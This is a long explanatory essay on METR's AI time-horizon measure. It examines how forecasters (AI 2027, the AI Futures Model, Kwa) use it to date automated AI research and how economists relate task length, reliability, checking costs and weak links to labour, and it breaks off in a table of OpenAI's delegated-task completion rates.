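The best-known version is the forecast behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, denies in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that it relies too heavily on METR's trend, but calls a straight line "a great place for a forecast to start".

### Reaching the required horizon

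Continued growth in time horizons is the best-supported part of the argument. Horizons have grown quickly since 2019, and recent forecasts for 2026 were mostly too low. But the *AI 2027* forecast depends on an 80% horizon of months or years, far beyond anything METR has measured. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Reaching one work year, or 2,000 hours, would take another 10.7 doublings. Models would get there in spring 2029 if horizons doubled every 3.6 months, and in spring 2032 if they doubled every seven months.

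Slower growth would only delay H, as long as growth doesn't stop. But there would still be no practical way to check that a model had a year-long horizon. METR already has to estimate most task lengths in its newest suite.

### Choosing H

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI agent that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The coding tasks include setting up experiments but not deciding which ones to run, so a superhuman coder would automate programming but not necessarily research.

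Eli Lifland reasoned that an AI should be able to automate large coding projects if it could fairly consistently complete real work tasks that take the best people six months. For tasks like METR's, he raised that figure twentyfold to ten years, because real work has difficulties that the tests lack and METR's contractors were slower than top engineers who know the code. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

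Nikola Jurkovic chose a time horizon of a month and a half. METR's contractors had a measured one of only about 90 minutes, so Jurkovic thought an AI might outperform people at many coding tasks long before it could do ten-year projects.

They both used a success rate of 80%. An AI with the same mix of strengths and weaknesses as people could replace them at a success rate somewhat below 50%, partly because METR sets task lengths using only successful human attempts. AI models in 2025 had much more uneven abilities, so Lifland thought they might need a rate above 90%. He expected superhuman coders to be less uneven, so he chose 80%, which also let him use METR's published figures.

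H is a judgement because nobody has yet measured the horizon of an AI that has replaced a company's programmers. The table shows how much the date changes with H, using the forecast's starting point of 15 minutes in March 2025 and its central doubling time of 4.5 months. The last column assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The dates leave out smaller adjustments for cost, speed and unreleased models, as well as any effect of AI on the pace of research.

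| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Date with constant doubling time | Date with shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (low end of Lifland's interval) | 9.3 | September 2028 | July 2027 |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 9.9 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 6 months (Lifland, for real work) | 12.0 | September 2029 | November 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland, for METR's tasks) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
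| 1,200 years (high end of Lifland's interval) | 23.2 | November 2033 | August 2028 |

Lifland's and Jurkovic's choices of H give dates more than two years apart if the doubling time is constant, but only eight months apart if doublings get shorter. Lifland gave each of these cases a 45% probability and gave 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's probabilities were similar.

### From test tasks to an engineer's job

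The main objection to inferring from a time horizon that an AI has an engineer's abilities is that engineers do much more than complete well-specified tasks. They work in enormous codebases, often without a test to check whether they have succeeded. Raising H allows for this only crudely, since it treats every missing skill as extra task length.

Lifland and Jurkovic's other model, which Lifland trusted more, deals with the missing skills separately. It starts when AI roughly matches what the best person could achieve in eight hours on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems, which they expected in 2026. The model then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between RE-Bench and the real job. Forecasters from FutureSearch, which also contributed to the forecast, made their own estimates. The table gives the median estimates in months, assuming AI kept improving at its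 2024 pace.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Task length accounts for almost half of Jurkovic's total but only about a sixth of FutureSearch's. The forecasters therefore disagreed more about how much else AI would have to learn than about how soon it could do long tasks.

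Some of the estimates draw on data. To estimate the gap created by the lack of ready-made tests, Jurkovic looked at how far success on METR's messier tasks lagged behind that on tidier ones. The lag was about 15 months for tasks shorter than an hour and seven months for longer ones. But even METR's messier tasks are much tidier than most research, and Lifland's 80% interval for the same gap ran from less than a month to almost four years.

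In April 2025, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027 in the model that extended the horizon trend and December 2028 in the model with gaps. His overall forecast, which also allowed for factors outside the models, was 2030, compared with 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch.

### Criticism of the *AI 2027* forecast

Much of *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal (2025), concerns the assumption that each doubling might take less time than the last. Under that assumption, with the forecast's numbers, horizons would become infinite within 45 months, so every possible H would arrive before 2029. This is why the dates in the last column of the table on H are so close together.

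The starting horizon has little effect on the forecast. If models in March 2025 had had an 80% horizon of one second instead of 15 minutes, they would be forecast to reach a ten-year horizon only about five months later. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be 44 months. Because the forecast depends so little on what AI can do today, METR's measurements give it little support.

Lifland responds to this problem by arguing that someone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also think it less likely that growth is already accelerating. In May 2025, he changed the model so that acceleration became more likely as horizons grew. This fits the usual reason for expecting acceleration, which is that very long tasks may require few new skills. The forecast still depends on a guess about when acceleration begins.

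This and other corrections moved the horizon model's median from August 2027 to February 2029. Most of the delay came from better modelling of diminishing returns to research; the change to acceleration added only about five months. titotal wrote most of the critique before seeing the new version, but thought most of the objections still applied.

Lifland and Jurkovic later withdrew one of their arguments for accelerating growth, that companies were releasing new models sooner after training them. They also found a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before superhuman coders arrived. In their example, AI should have made progress 1.87 times as fast by the halfway point, but the program calculated 3.06. The bug changed the median date by about nine months. In December 2025, they added a notice that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

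### The AI Futures Model

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced these models with the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model's original version used time horizons to estimate how capable such an AI would have to be.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thinks is required for the Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

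Cutting H from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's new doubling time. That would be roughly a third of the change in his forecast date. He reasonably reconsidered H after seeing how useful Opus 4.6 was in practice, but no test had shown that a one-year horizon would be enough.

The assumed shape of the growth curve matters even more. METR's Thomas Kwa found that changing one parameter, which controls whether horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

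Later in 2026, the model's developers began to rely mostly on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They had come to doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. A simple version of the new method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift needed for an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus one would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the required uplift to 40 would delay the Automated Coder by only five months. By comparison, Lifland's interval for H covers almost 14 doublings, or more than five years at the doubling time he used in 2025.

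However, uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon. The evidence Kokotajlo considered ranged from a METR study that found programmers working 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, an estimate METR thought was too low, to a survey of Anthropic staff whose average estimate was a factor of 4. Forecasters have a clearer idea of how much uplift full automation would require than of how much there is now.

### A model without time horizons

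Kwa presented a simpler alternative in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). R&D stands for research and development. The AI Futures Model had 33 parameters at the time, while Kwa's has eight and doesn't use time horizons at all. Kwa considered horizons too poorly defined to settle whether their growth is accelerating. The model has two equations:

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

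f = σ(v(log(CS) − log E))

S is software efficiency, which measures how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power, and S′ is how fast it grows. L is human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The constants α and ζ determine how much labour and computing power contribute. A higher β means improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

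People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so once AI can do half the tasks, they can put twice as much labour into each remaining one. When f reaches 99%, they can put in 100 times as much. The second equation makes f rise along an S-curve as C × S grows. E is the value of C × S at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation then spreads.

The median simulation reached 99% automation in 2032, though Kwa gives the date as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another. He wrote the model in about 15 hours and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. He left out accelerating horizons and complete automation to be conservative, and the model still predicted enormous growth in research output by 2035.

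The model replaces the choice of H with a judgement about how quickly automation spreads as AI improves. Kwa estimated that AI could already do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. Based on his range for v, raising that share from 50% to 73% could take between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold improvement in software efficiency. Although this range is wide, the results depend on it less than the AI Futures Model's results depended on its horizon parameter. Only a combination of slow automation and strongly diminishing returns pushed the date past 2036.

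METR suggests that researchers could estimate v from time horizons, perhaps with a correction for the difference between tests and real work. They could then use horizons to help track how fast automation is spreading, without having to specify the horizon length at which automation is complete.

### Whether automation speeds up AI progress

In the first careful experiment on how AI tools affect programmers' speed, METR (2025) asked experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects with and without AI. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI, although they believed it was making them faster. The result applies to the tools of early 2025, but it is still a good reason to be cautious about relying on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

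By 2026, AI was writing much more of the code. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Even so, Kwa (2026) argued that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

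More output per researcher doesn't necessarily make AI models improve faster, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed the pace of improvement directly. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff about 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews.

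METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused most of this acceleration, perhaps 80%. If both central estimates are right, AI's help was adding about 0.8 times the earlier pace of progress.

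The public evidence comes from Anthropic's capability index, AECI, not from time horizons. The index combines results from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. METR estimated that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

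When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A rise in the index could also have causes other than automated research. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written when there was less data, lists alternatives such as Anthropic catching up with its competitors and a one-time increase in training compute. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a comment on METR's chart, found that the scores also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. On that reading, progress still accelerated, but by less than METR's central estimate.

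Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can see that the index rose faster but can't check METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

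The assessment is still the best evidence that automation speeds up AI progress, because METR looked at models' capabilities as well as how busy or productive researchers seemed. It also surprised well-informed observers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

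### Acceleration before H

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would speed up algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in AI software, by a factor of about 8.5, while Jurkovic estimated 5.5. They assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from algorithms and half from computing power. If computing power kept growing at the same rate, overall progress would be 4.75 times as fast by Lifland's estimate and 3.25 by Jurkovic's.

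But the pace of Anthropic's progress may have doubled well before any model reached the values of H in these forecasts. In autumn 2026, the best reported 50% horizon was about one working week, and 80% horizons are several times shorter. If METR is right about the cause, AI can speed up research substantially while people still do much of the work. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking this possibility in a report on its models' risks.

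The forecasters' models allow for acceleration before H. In them, AI that speeds up research also makes horizons grow faster, so AI systems reach H sooner. This supports the claim that AI systems will reach H, but weakens the claim that faster change starts there. Kwa's model has no such starting point, because automation spreads gradually and never reaches 100%.

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a much larger increase in research labour. In Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), computing power keeps growing at its old rate, so software has to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute about equally to software progress, so labour has to increase by the square of that number, or four to nine times. The easiest improvements also run out sooner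 when research goes faster, so Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers may now be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

Anthropic staff informally reported a similar figure, about 12. This is weak confirmation, because developers in METR's 2025 experiment badly misjudged their own speed. In criticizing Anthropic's earlier risk report, METR also thought a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

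Cotra argues that acceleration could compound quickly, because better AI would speed up the research that produces the next AI. Extending the current pattern would lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. On the same simple assumptions, though, each further acceleration requires a much larger increase in labour. If software and computing power each supplied half of the original progress, doubling the overall pace would require software to improve three times as fast, which would take nine times the labour. Quadrupling the pace would require software to improve seven times as fast, which would take 49 times the labour, even before the easiest improvements run out.

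AI might provide that much labour, since companies can run many copies and each new model can do more of the work. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out, so outsiders can't judge whether computing power for experiments is about to become one.

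## Task length as a measure of labour

While forecasters of automated AI research are interested in one kind of work, economists study all kinds and measure most of it in hours. Employers pay by the hour or month, lawyers and consultants bill for their time, and productivity statistics report output per hour. Unlike an exam score, a time horizon seems to convert directly into a value of labour. If an agent can complete a task that takes a person eight hours, and the person earns $60 an hour, the agent appears to supply $480 of labour.

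A horizon measures the length of a single task, not an amount of work. The value of an agent's labour also depends on how many such tasks there are, what each run costs, how long people spend checking the results, and what else goes wrong when one task fails.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists usually analyse automation with the task-based model, which David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane popularised in a 2003 study of how computers changed work. They treated each occupation as a bundle of tasks. They argued that computers replaced people at routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and made people more productive at solving unfamiliar problems and communicating. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later built a theory of the wider economy on the same idea. In their version, firms assign each task to people or machines, automation takes some tasks away from people, and the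 economy also creates new tasks for them.

In these models, a machine that can do a task doesn't necessarily get to do it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, state the condition for automating a task as:

ψₖ/r ≥ ψₗ/w

Here ψₖ is how much of the task one unit of capital can do, r is the price of that capital, ψₗ is how much one worker can do, and w is the wage. The firm uses whichever gives more output per dollar. If a programmer paid $60 an hour needs two hours for a task, the firm will use an agent only if it costs less than $120 per completed task, including the cost of its failures.

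The condition also implies that switching from a worker to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because the two cost the same when the firm switches. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the difference in their rates of improvement was at least three percentage points a year in the US industries they studied.

Economists also need to know how much time people spend on each task. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) splits this into how often a task comes up and how long it takes each time, such as five 30-minute meetings a week. A time horizon relates only to how long a task takes each time. Suppose someone spends eight hours a week answering 96 requests, at five minutes each, and another eight writing one report. An agent with a short time horizon could handle all the requests, which make up 99% of the tasks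 but only half the hours.

### Why an eight-hour horizon isn't a day's work

METR gives three reasons why an agent with an eight-hour horizon couldn't automate all jobs.

METR's task lengths reflect how long tasks take people who are new to a project. At the ratios Kwa and colleagues found between contractors' and maintainers' times, an eight-hour task would take a maintainer between 27 minutes and an hour and a half. Even if the ratio were much smaller, the task would take an experienced employee less than a full day.

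METR's second reason is that horizons vary between fields, and are far shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software work. One horizon therefore can't describe a job that involves both programming and clicking through forms.

Finally, most jobs involve other people and loosely specified tasks that someone has to judge because a program can't score them. METR reports that agents did substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

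Reliability is also a problem, even for work that closely resembles the tests. An agent with an eight-hour horizon fails half of eight-hour tasks. In an essay on why agents with one-hour horizons had not automated hour-long tasks, Epoch AI argued that requiring high reliability could shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold. It also noted that tasks in real jobs are bundled together and hard to separate.

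The inference can also be too pessimistic, because few people spend a whole day on one indivisible task. With a typical success curve, an agent with an eight-hour horizon would complete a half-hour task 90% of the time. If a day consisted of 16 such tasks, the agent would complete about 14 of them on average. But if it had to get all 16 right, and the results were independent, it would succeed on only 19% of days. How much of a day's work the agent can do therefore depends on how the day divides into tasks and whether those tasks rely on each other.

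### Separate tasks and linked tasks

In a slightly more realistic job, 60% of the hours might go to half-hour tasks, 25% to four-hour tasks and 15% to 40-hour tasks. The table applies METR's success curve to this job, with a steepness (β) of 0.8, close to GPT-5's.

| Task length | Share of hours | Success with a 2-hour horizon | Success with a 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 60% | 75% | 94% |
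| 4 hours | 25% | 36% | 75% |
| 40 hours | 15% | 8% | 32% |
| **Expected share of hours completed** | | **55%** | **80%** |
| **Chance of completing one task of each length** | | **2%** | **23%** |

If the tasks are separate, the share of the work the agent completes is the average of its success rates, weighted by each task length's share of the hours. With the shorter horizon, this is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.15 × 0.08, or about 55%. Making the horizon eight times as long raises the share to 80%, which is less than one and a half times as much work. Nearly half of the increase comes from half-hour tasks, which the agent already completed three times out of four.

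The agent appears to do much more of the job when we count tasks instead of hours. This job has 320 half-hour tasks and nearly 17 four-hour tasks for every 40-hour task. Because nearly all the tasks are short, the agent would complete 73% of them with the two-hour horizon and 93% with the longer one.

Suppose a project needs one task of each length and fails if any task fails. The three success rates multiply, so the agent completes the project 2% of the time with a two-hour horizon and 23% of the time with a 16-hour horizon. The longer horizon raised the completed hours by less than half, but it makes the whole project ten times as likely to succeed.

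Multiplying assumes that the three results are independent. An agent that does one part well might be more likely to do the others well, but its chance of completing the project still can't exceed its chance on the hardest part. That chance is 8% with the two-hour horizon and 32% with the 16-hour one. Giving the hardest part to a person changes the result much more. The agent would then complete both of the other tasks 27% of the time with the two-hour horizon and 71% with the 16-hour one.

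Most jobs probably fall between these two cases, since colleagues often notice a mistake and fix it before it ruins the project. A time horizon does not indicate where a particular job falls.

### Weak links

Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory describes work whose tasks depend on one another. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the theory, a product's value depends on the quality of every task multiplied together, so one badly done task can waste a lot of good work on the others.

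In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest. Suppose, for example, that a job's output is the product of the quality of its two tasks, and that the worker's quality on each equals the share of the day spent on it. A worker who splits the day evenly produces 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If a machine takes over one task and only matches the worker's earlier quality of 0.5, the worker can spend the whole day on the other, and output doubles to 0.5 × 1, or 0.5.

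This is why partial automation can raise a worker's income. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices of how exposed jobs are to AI overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other, because these indices add up the risk task by task. The 55% and 80% in the example are sums of this kind, so they don't measure the share of workers an employer no longer needs, even if every success rate is right.

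Jones and Tonetti use a less extreme form of dependence, which they call weak links. They combine the outputs of all tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, into total output, Y:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. With σ at 0.5 and ten tasks that each have an output of 1, total output is 0.1. If machines could do eight of the tasks in unlimited amounts, total output would rise only fivefold, to 0.5, or 25-fold if the workers from those eight tasks all moved to the other two. Output would remain limited until machines could do those two tasks as well.

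Jones and Tonetti's growth forecast depends heavily on whether AI continues the historical pattern of automation. When they assume it does, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume instead that AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. These results are preliminary. To estimate which tasks machines had taken over in the past, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

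*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, the hard-to-automate tasks that limit growth. Economists expect a few such tasks to hold back growth for decades, while many AI researchers and executives expect AI to have a large effect within years. METR's trend can't settle the disagreement because it tracks how quickly agents improve at software tasks, which they do comparatively well, whereas growth in weak-link models depends on the tasks that machines take over last. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't speed up until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

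### When an unreliable agent pays

An employer can profit from an agent that often fails, provided that checking its work is quick. Suppose that a person needs t hours for a task, the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person needs c hours to check the result. If the check reveals every failure, and the person then does the task from scratch, the expected human time is:

c + (1 − p)t

This is less than t, the time without the agent, when:

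c < pt

When a task is at an agent's 50% horizon, using the agent saves time only if checking its work takes less than half as long as doing the task. In the example, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would save time on a four-hour task if checking took less than three hours, and on a 40-hour task if it took less than 13. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the limits would be about an hour and a half for the four-hour task and a little over three hours for the 40-hour task.

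A long task can therefore be worth giving to an agent that will probably fail it, provided the result is quick to check. Running a program to see whether it works may take minutes, but checking a piece of research may mean repeating most of it. An agent saves no time if checking its work takes as long as doing the task.

If the person instead reruns the agent after each failure, they check 1/p attempts on average. The agent saves time when c/p is less than t, which is the same condition. This holds only if every attempt has the same independent chance of success. Agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so after one or two failures the person would often do better to take over.

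Some failures also get past the check. Let d be the share of failures that the person catches, and L the cost of an uncaught failure, measured in hours of work. The condition becomes:

c < pt − (1 − p)(1 − d)(L − t)

Suppose an agent succeeds 75% of the time on a four-hour task, and the person checking its work catches nine in ten failures. If each uncaught failure leads to the loss of 40 hours of work, checking has to take less than 2.1 hours for the agent to save time on average, compared with 3 hours if every failure is caught. If the loss is 200 hours, using the agent wastes time on average even if checking takes no time. If the loss is 2,000 hours and checking takes one hour, the agent has to succeed more than 98.5% of the time. METR similarly judged, in its January note on limitations, that some tasks need a success rate above 98% because failures are serious and hard to detect. However,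 the calculation assumes that people doing the task themselves never make mistakes. If they also make serious ones, an agent could be worth using at a lower success rate.

Checking more carefully usually catches more failures, but each further improvement takes more effort. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this choice and finds that a small change in the ability of the AI or the worker can make the worker switch abruptly from doing everything personally to checking the AI's output, or from checking it to accepting it unread. A smooth rise in horizons could therefore lead to sudden changes in how people use agents.

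In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find another source of sudden change. In their model, a firm can let an AI do several steps in a row and check only the final output. In their example, a data scientist has an AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, then reads only the report. Each added step makes the AI more likely to fail somewhere but doesn't require another check.

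Suppose a job has two four-hour steps, each with a 75% success rate, and any check takes one hour. Under the rule for a single task, checking after each step takes an expected 2 hours per step, or 4 in total. Checking only at the end, and redoing both steps after a failure, takes an expected 4.5 hours. At a 90% success rate, checking after each step takes 2.8 hours and checking only at the end takes about 2.5. Checking only at the end becomes faster above a success rate of about 85%, so an improvement that hardly changes the time spent on one step can change how a firm organises the whole job.

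Giving an AI a step that people do better can even make sense if leaving it to a person would interrupt the chain and require an extra check. Demirer and colleagues found that steps done by AI clustered in documented business processes, and that AI was more likely to do a step when it also did the neighbouring ones. These patterns are consistent with their theory, but they don't prove that avoiding extra checks was the reason.

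### The cost of running an agent

The checking rule so far leaves out what the employer pays to run the agent. If a is the cost of a run, measured in hours of the worker's wages, the basic condition becomes c + a < pt. METR's chart gives no information about a, because METR tries to measure the best performance a model can reach, without trying to keep spending low.

In December 2025, the philosopher Ord estimated the cost of AI agents' work in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He took a METR chart showing how models' horizons rose with the amount spent on them, and divided the spending at each point by the horizon it achieved. This gave the cost of having a model do work that would take a human an hour, which he compared with $120 an hour for a software engineer.

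At their cheapest, the agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour. They cost much more near the limits of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes but $120 an hour at two hours, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

At the 45-minute horizon, running GPT-5 would cost as much as about 5 minutes of the engineer's time. Under the checking rule, with a 50% success rate, using it would save money if checking took less than about 18 minutes. At two hours, running GPT-5 would cost as much as having the engineer do the task, and it would still fail half the time.

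Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that practical uses would fall further behind METR's trend. His method probably overstates the costs. A model's measured horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, so the budget has to be large enough for those tasks too. Dividing that budget by the shorter horizon gives a higher hourly cost than that of a typical task near the horizon. Ord also warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on an older, expensive model, and that the real prices might be several times lower.

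His distinction between what an agent can do and what is worth paying for remains useful. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators publish the cost of running their benchmarks and consider it when judging the real-world impact of AI.

### How economists use and criticise the measure

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes furthest in turning METR's trend into a quantity of labour. Tadepalli asks whether AI research could keep accelerating without adding computing power or human researchers. The answer depends partly on how quickly AI takes over research tasks, but nobody has a complete list of those tasks or a record of which ones AI can do.

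Tadepalli therefore estimates the share from task lengths. He assumes that an AI completes every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He also assumes that the share of working hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), a pattern called a Pareto tail. Based on 96 of METR's tasks with human baselines, he estimates k at 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the remaining work.

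This is faster than METR's own success curves allow. With a β of 0.8, doubling the horizon multiplies an agent's odds of failure on every task by 0.57, so the expected share of hours it fails to complete can fall by at most 43%, whatever the mix of task lengths. In the example job, going from an 8-hour to a 16-hour horizon reduces that share by only about a quarter, from 27% to 20%.

Tadepalli's main result still holds after the correction. In his model, research keeps accelerating only if two ratios are both above 1. The capability ratio, which concerns the share of tasks AI can do, is 3.45. The efficiency ratio, which concerns how much research AI produces with a given amount of computing power, is only 1.07. Replacing 1.31 with 0.8 would lower the capability ratio to about 2.1, so efficiency would still be the likelier obstacle.

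Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though he cautions that this is not the probability of such an acceleration. Knowing the exact growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45%. The estimate of k is a weaker part of the argument, because METR chose its tasks to test AI models, and their lengths don't show how researchers divide their time.

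Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, dispute that success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer. They asked experienced workers to rate AI answers to more than 6,000 kinds of task from a US government database of occupations. An answer counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 7 percentage points from the average of 60%. When they analysed METR's data in a similar way, the slope was four times as steep.

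They call the pattern in METR's data a crashing wave, in which AI quickly goes from failing at tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them. Their own data look more like a rising tide, with gradual improvement on both short and long tasks. They found no clear relationship between task length and AI success in about half of the occupational groups. A time horizon would be of little use in those groups, since knowing how long a task takes wouldn't help an employer decide whether to give it to an AI.

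A doubling of the time horizon also means a smaller gain in success when the curve is flat. Mertens and colleagues estimate that horizons in their data doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's tasks. But at a 60% success rate, their curve implies a gain of about 2 percentage points on a given task per doubling, compared with 12 under METR's formula with a β of 0.8. In the example job, an eightfold longer horizon would raise the share of hours completed by about 6 percentage points on a curve like theirs, instead of 25. Mertens and colleagues reasonably prefer to track success rates, which rose from 60% to over 70% on 90-minute tasks between mid-2024 and late 2025.

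The survey's design may explain part of the difference. Every prompt contained all the information needed, and the AI gave a single answer of no more than 700 words. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out work that involves opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people. Length may matter most in such work, because an agent has more chances to make mistakes and has to recover from them. Mertens and colleagues tested some other explanations and found them unconvincing. For example, workers' estimates of task length would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

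Other uses of METR's trend are more limited. *The Customer Is the Builder*, which extends the trend to a work year, also checks whether the trend before coding agents took off predicted the scores of later models. It notes that even a successful prediction couldn't show when customers will stop buying software from vendors. In February 2026, Epoch AI applied the trend to a single job, which is much safer than applying it to a whole occupation. The job, which came from one of its own researchers, was to rebuild a website for an economic model. An AI had produced a working site, but many of the site's predictions differed greatly from those of the real model. Epoch AI expected agents to manage day-long tasks half the time by the end of the year, and thought the trend applied reasonably well because the job was well-defined software work.

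Tom Cunningham, an economist who previously worked at OpenAI studying how people use ChatGPT, now works at METR on time horizons and on models of self-improving AI. According to METR's January note, doubling the horizon might halve how often people have to step in, but the remaining failures would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. To convert a horizon into a productivity gain, researchers would therefore have to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking and doing parts of the work themselves, for tasks of different lengths and agents with different horizons. METR suggests using screen recordings or the logs of programming tools, since its test results contain none of this information.

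## How AI does on real work compared with the tests

In 2026, OpenAI and Google began publishing figures on how well agents do the work that the companies' own staff give them. These figures can be used to estimate a workplace horizon, the length of delegated tasks, measured by how long they would take a person, that agents complete at a given success rate. In autumn 2026, the 80% workplace horizon was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon for comparable models were six to seven hours.

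### OpenAI's delegated research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, covers research tasks that staff gave to coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) lists the estimated share that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
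| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

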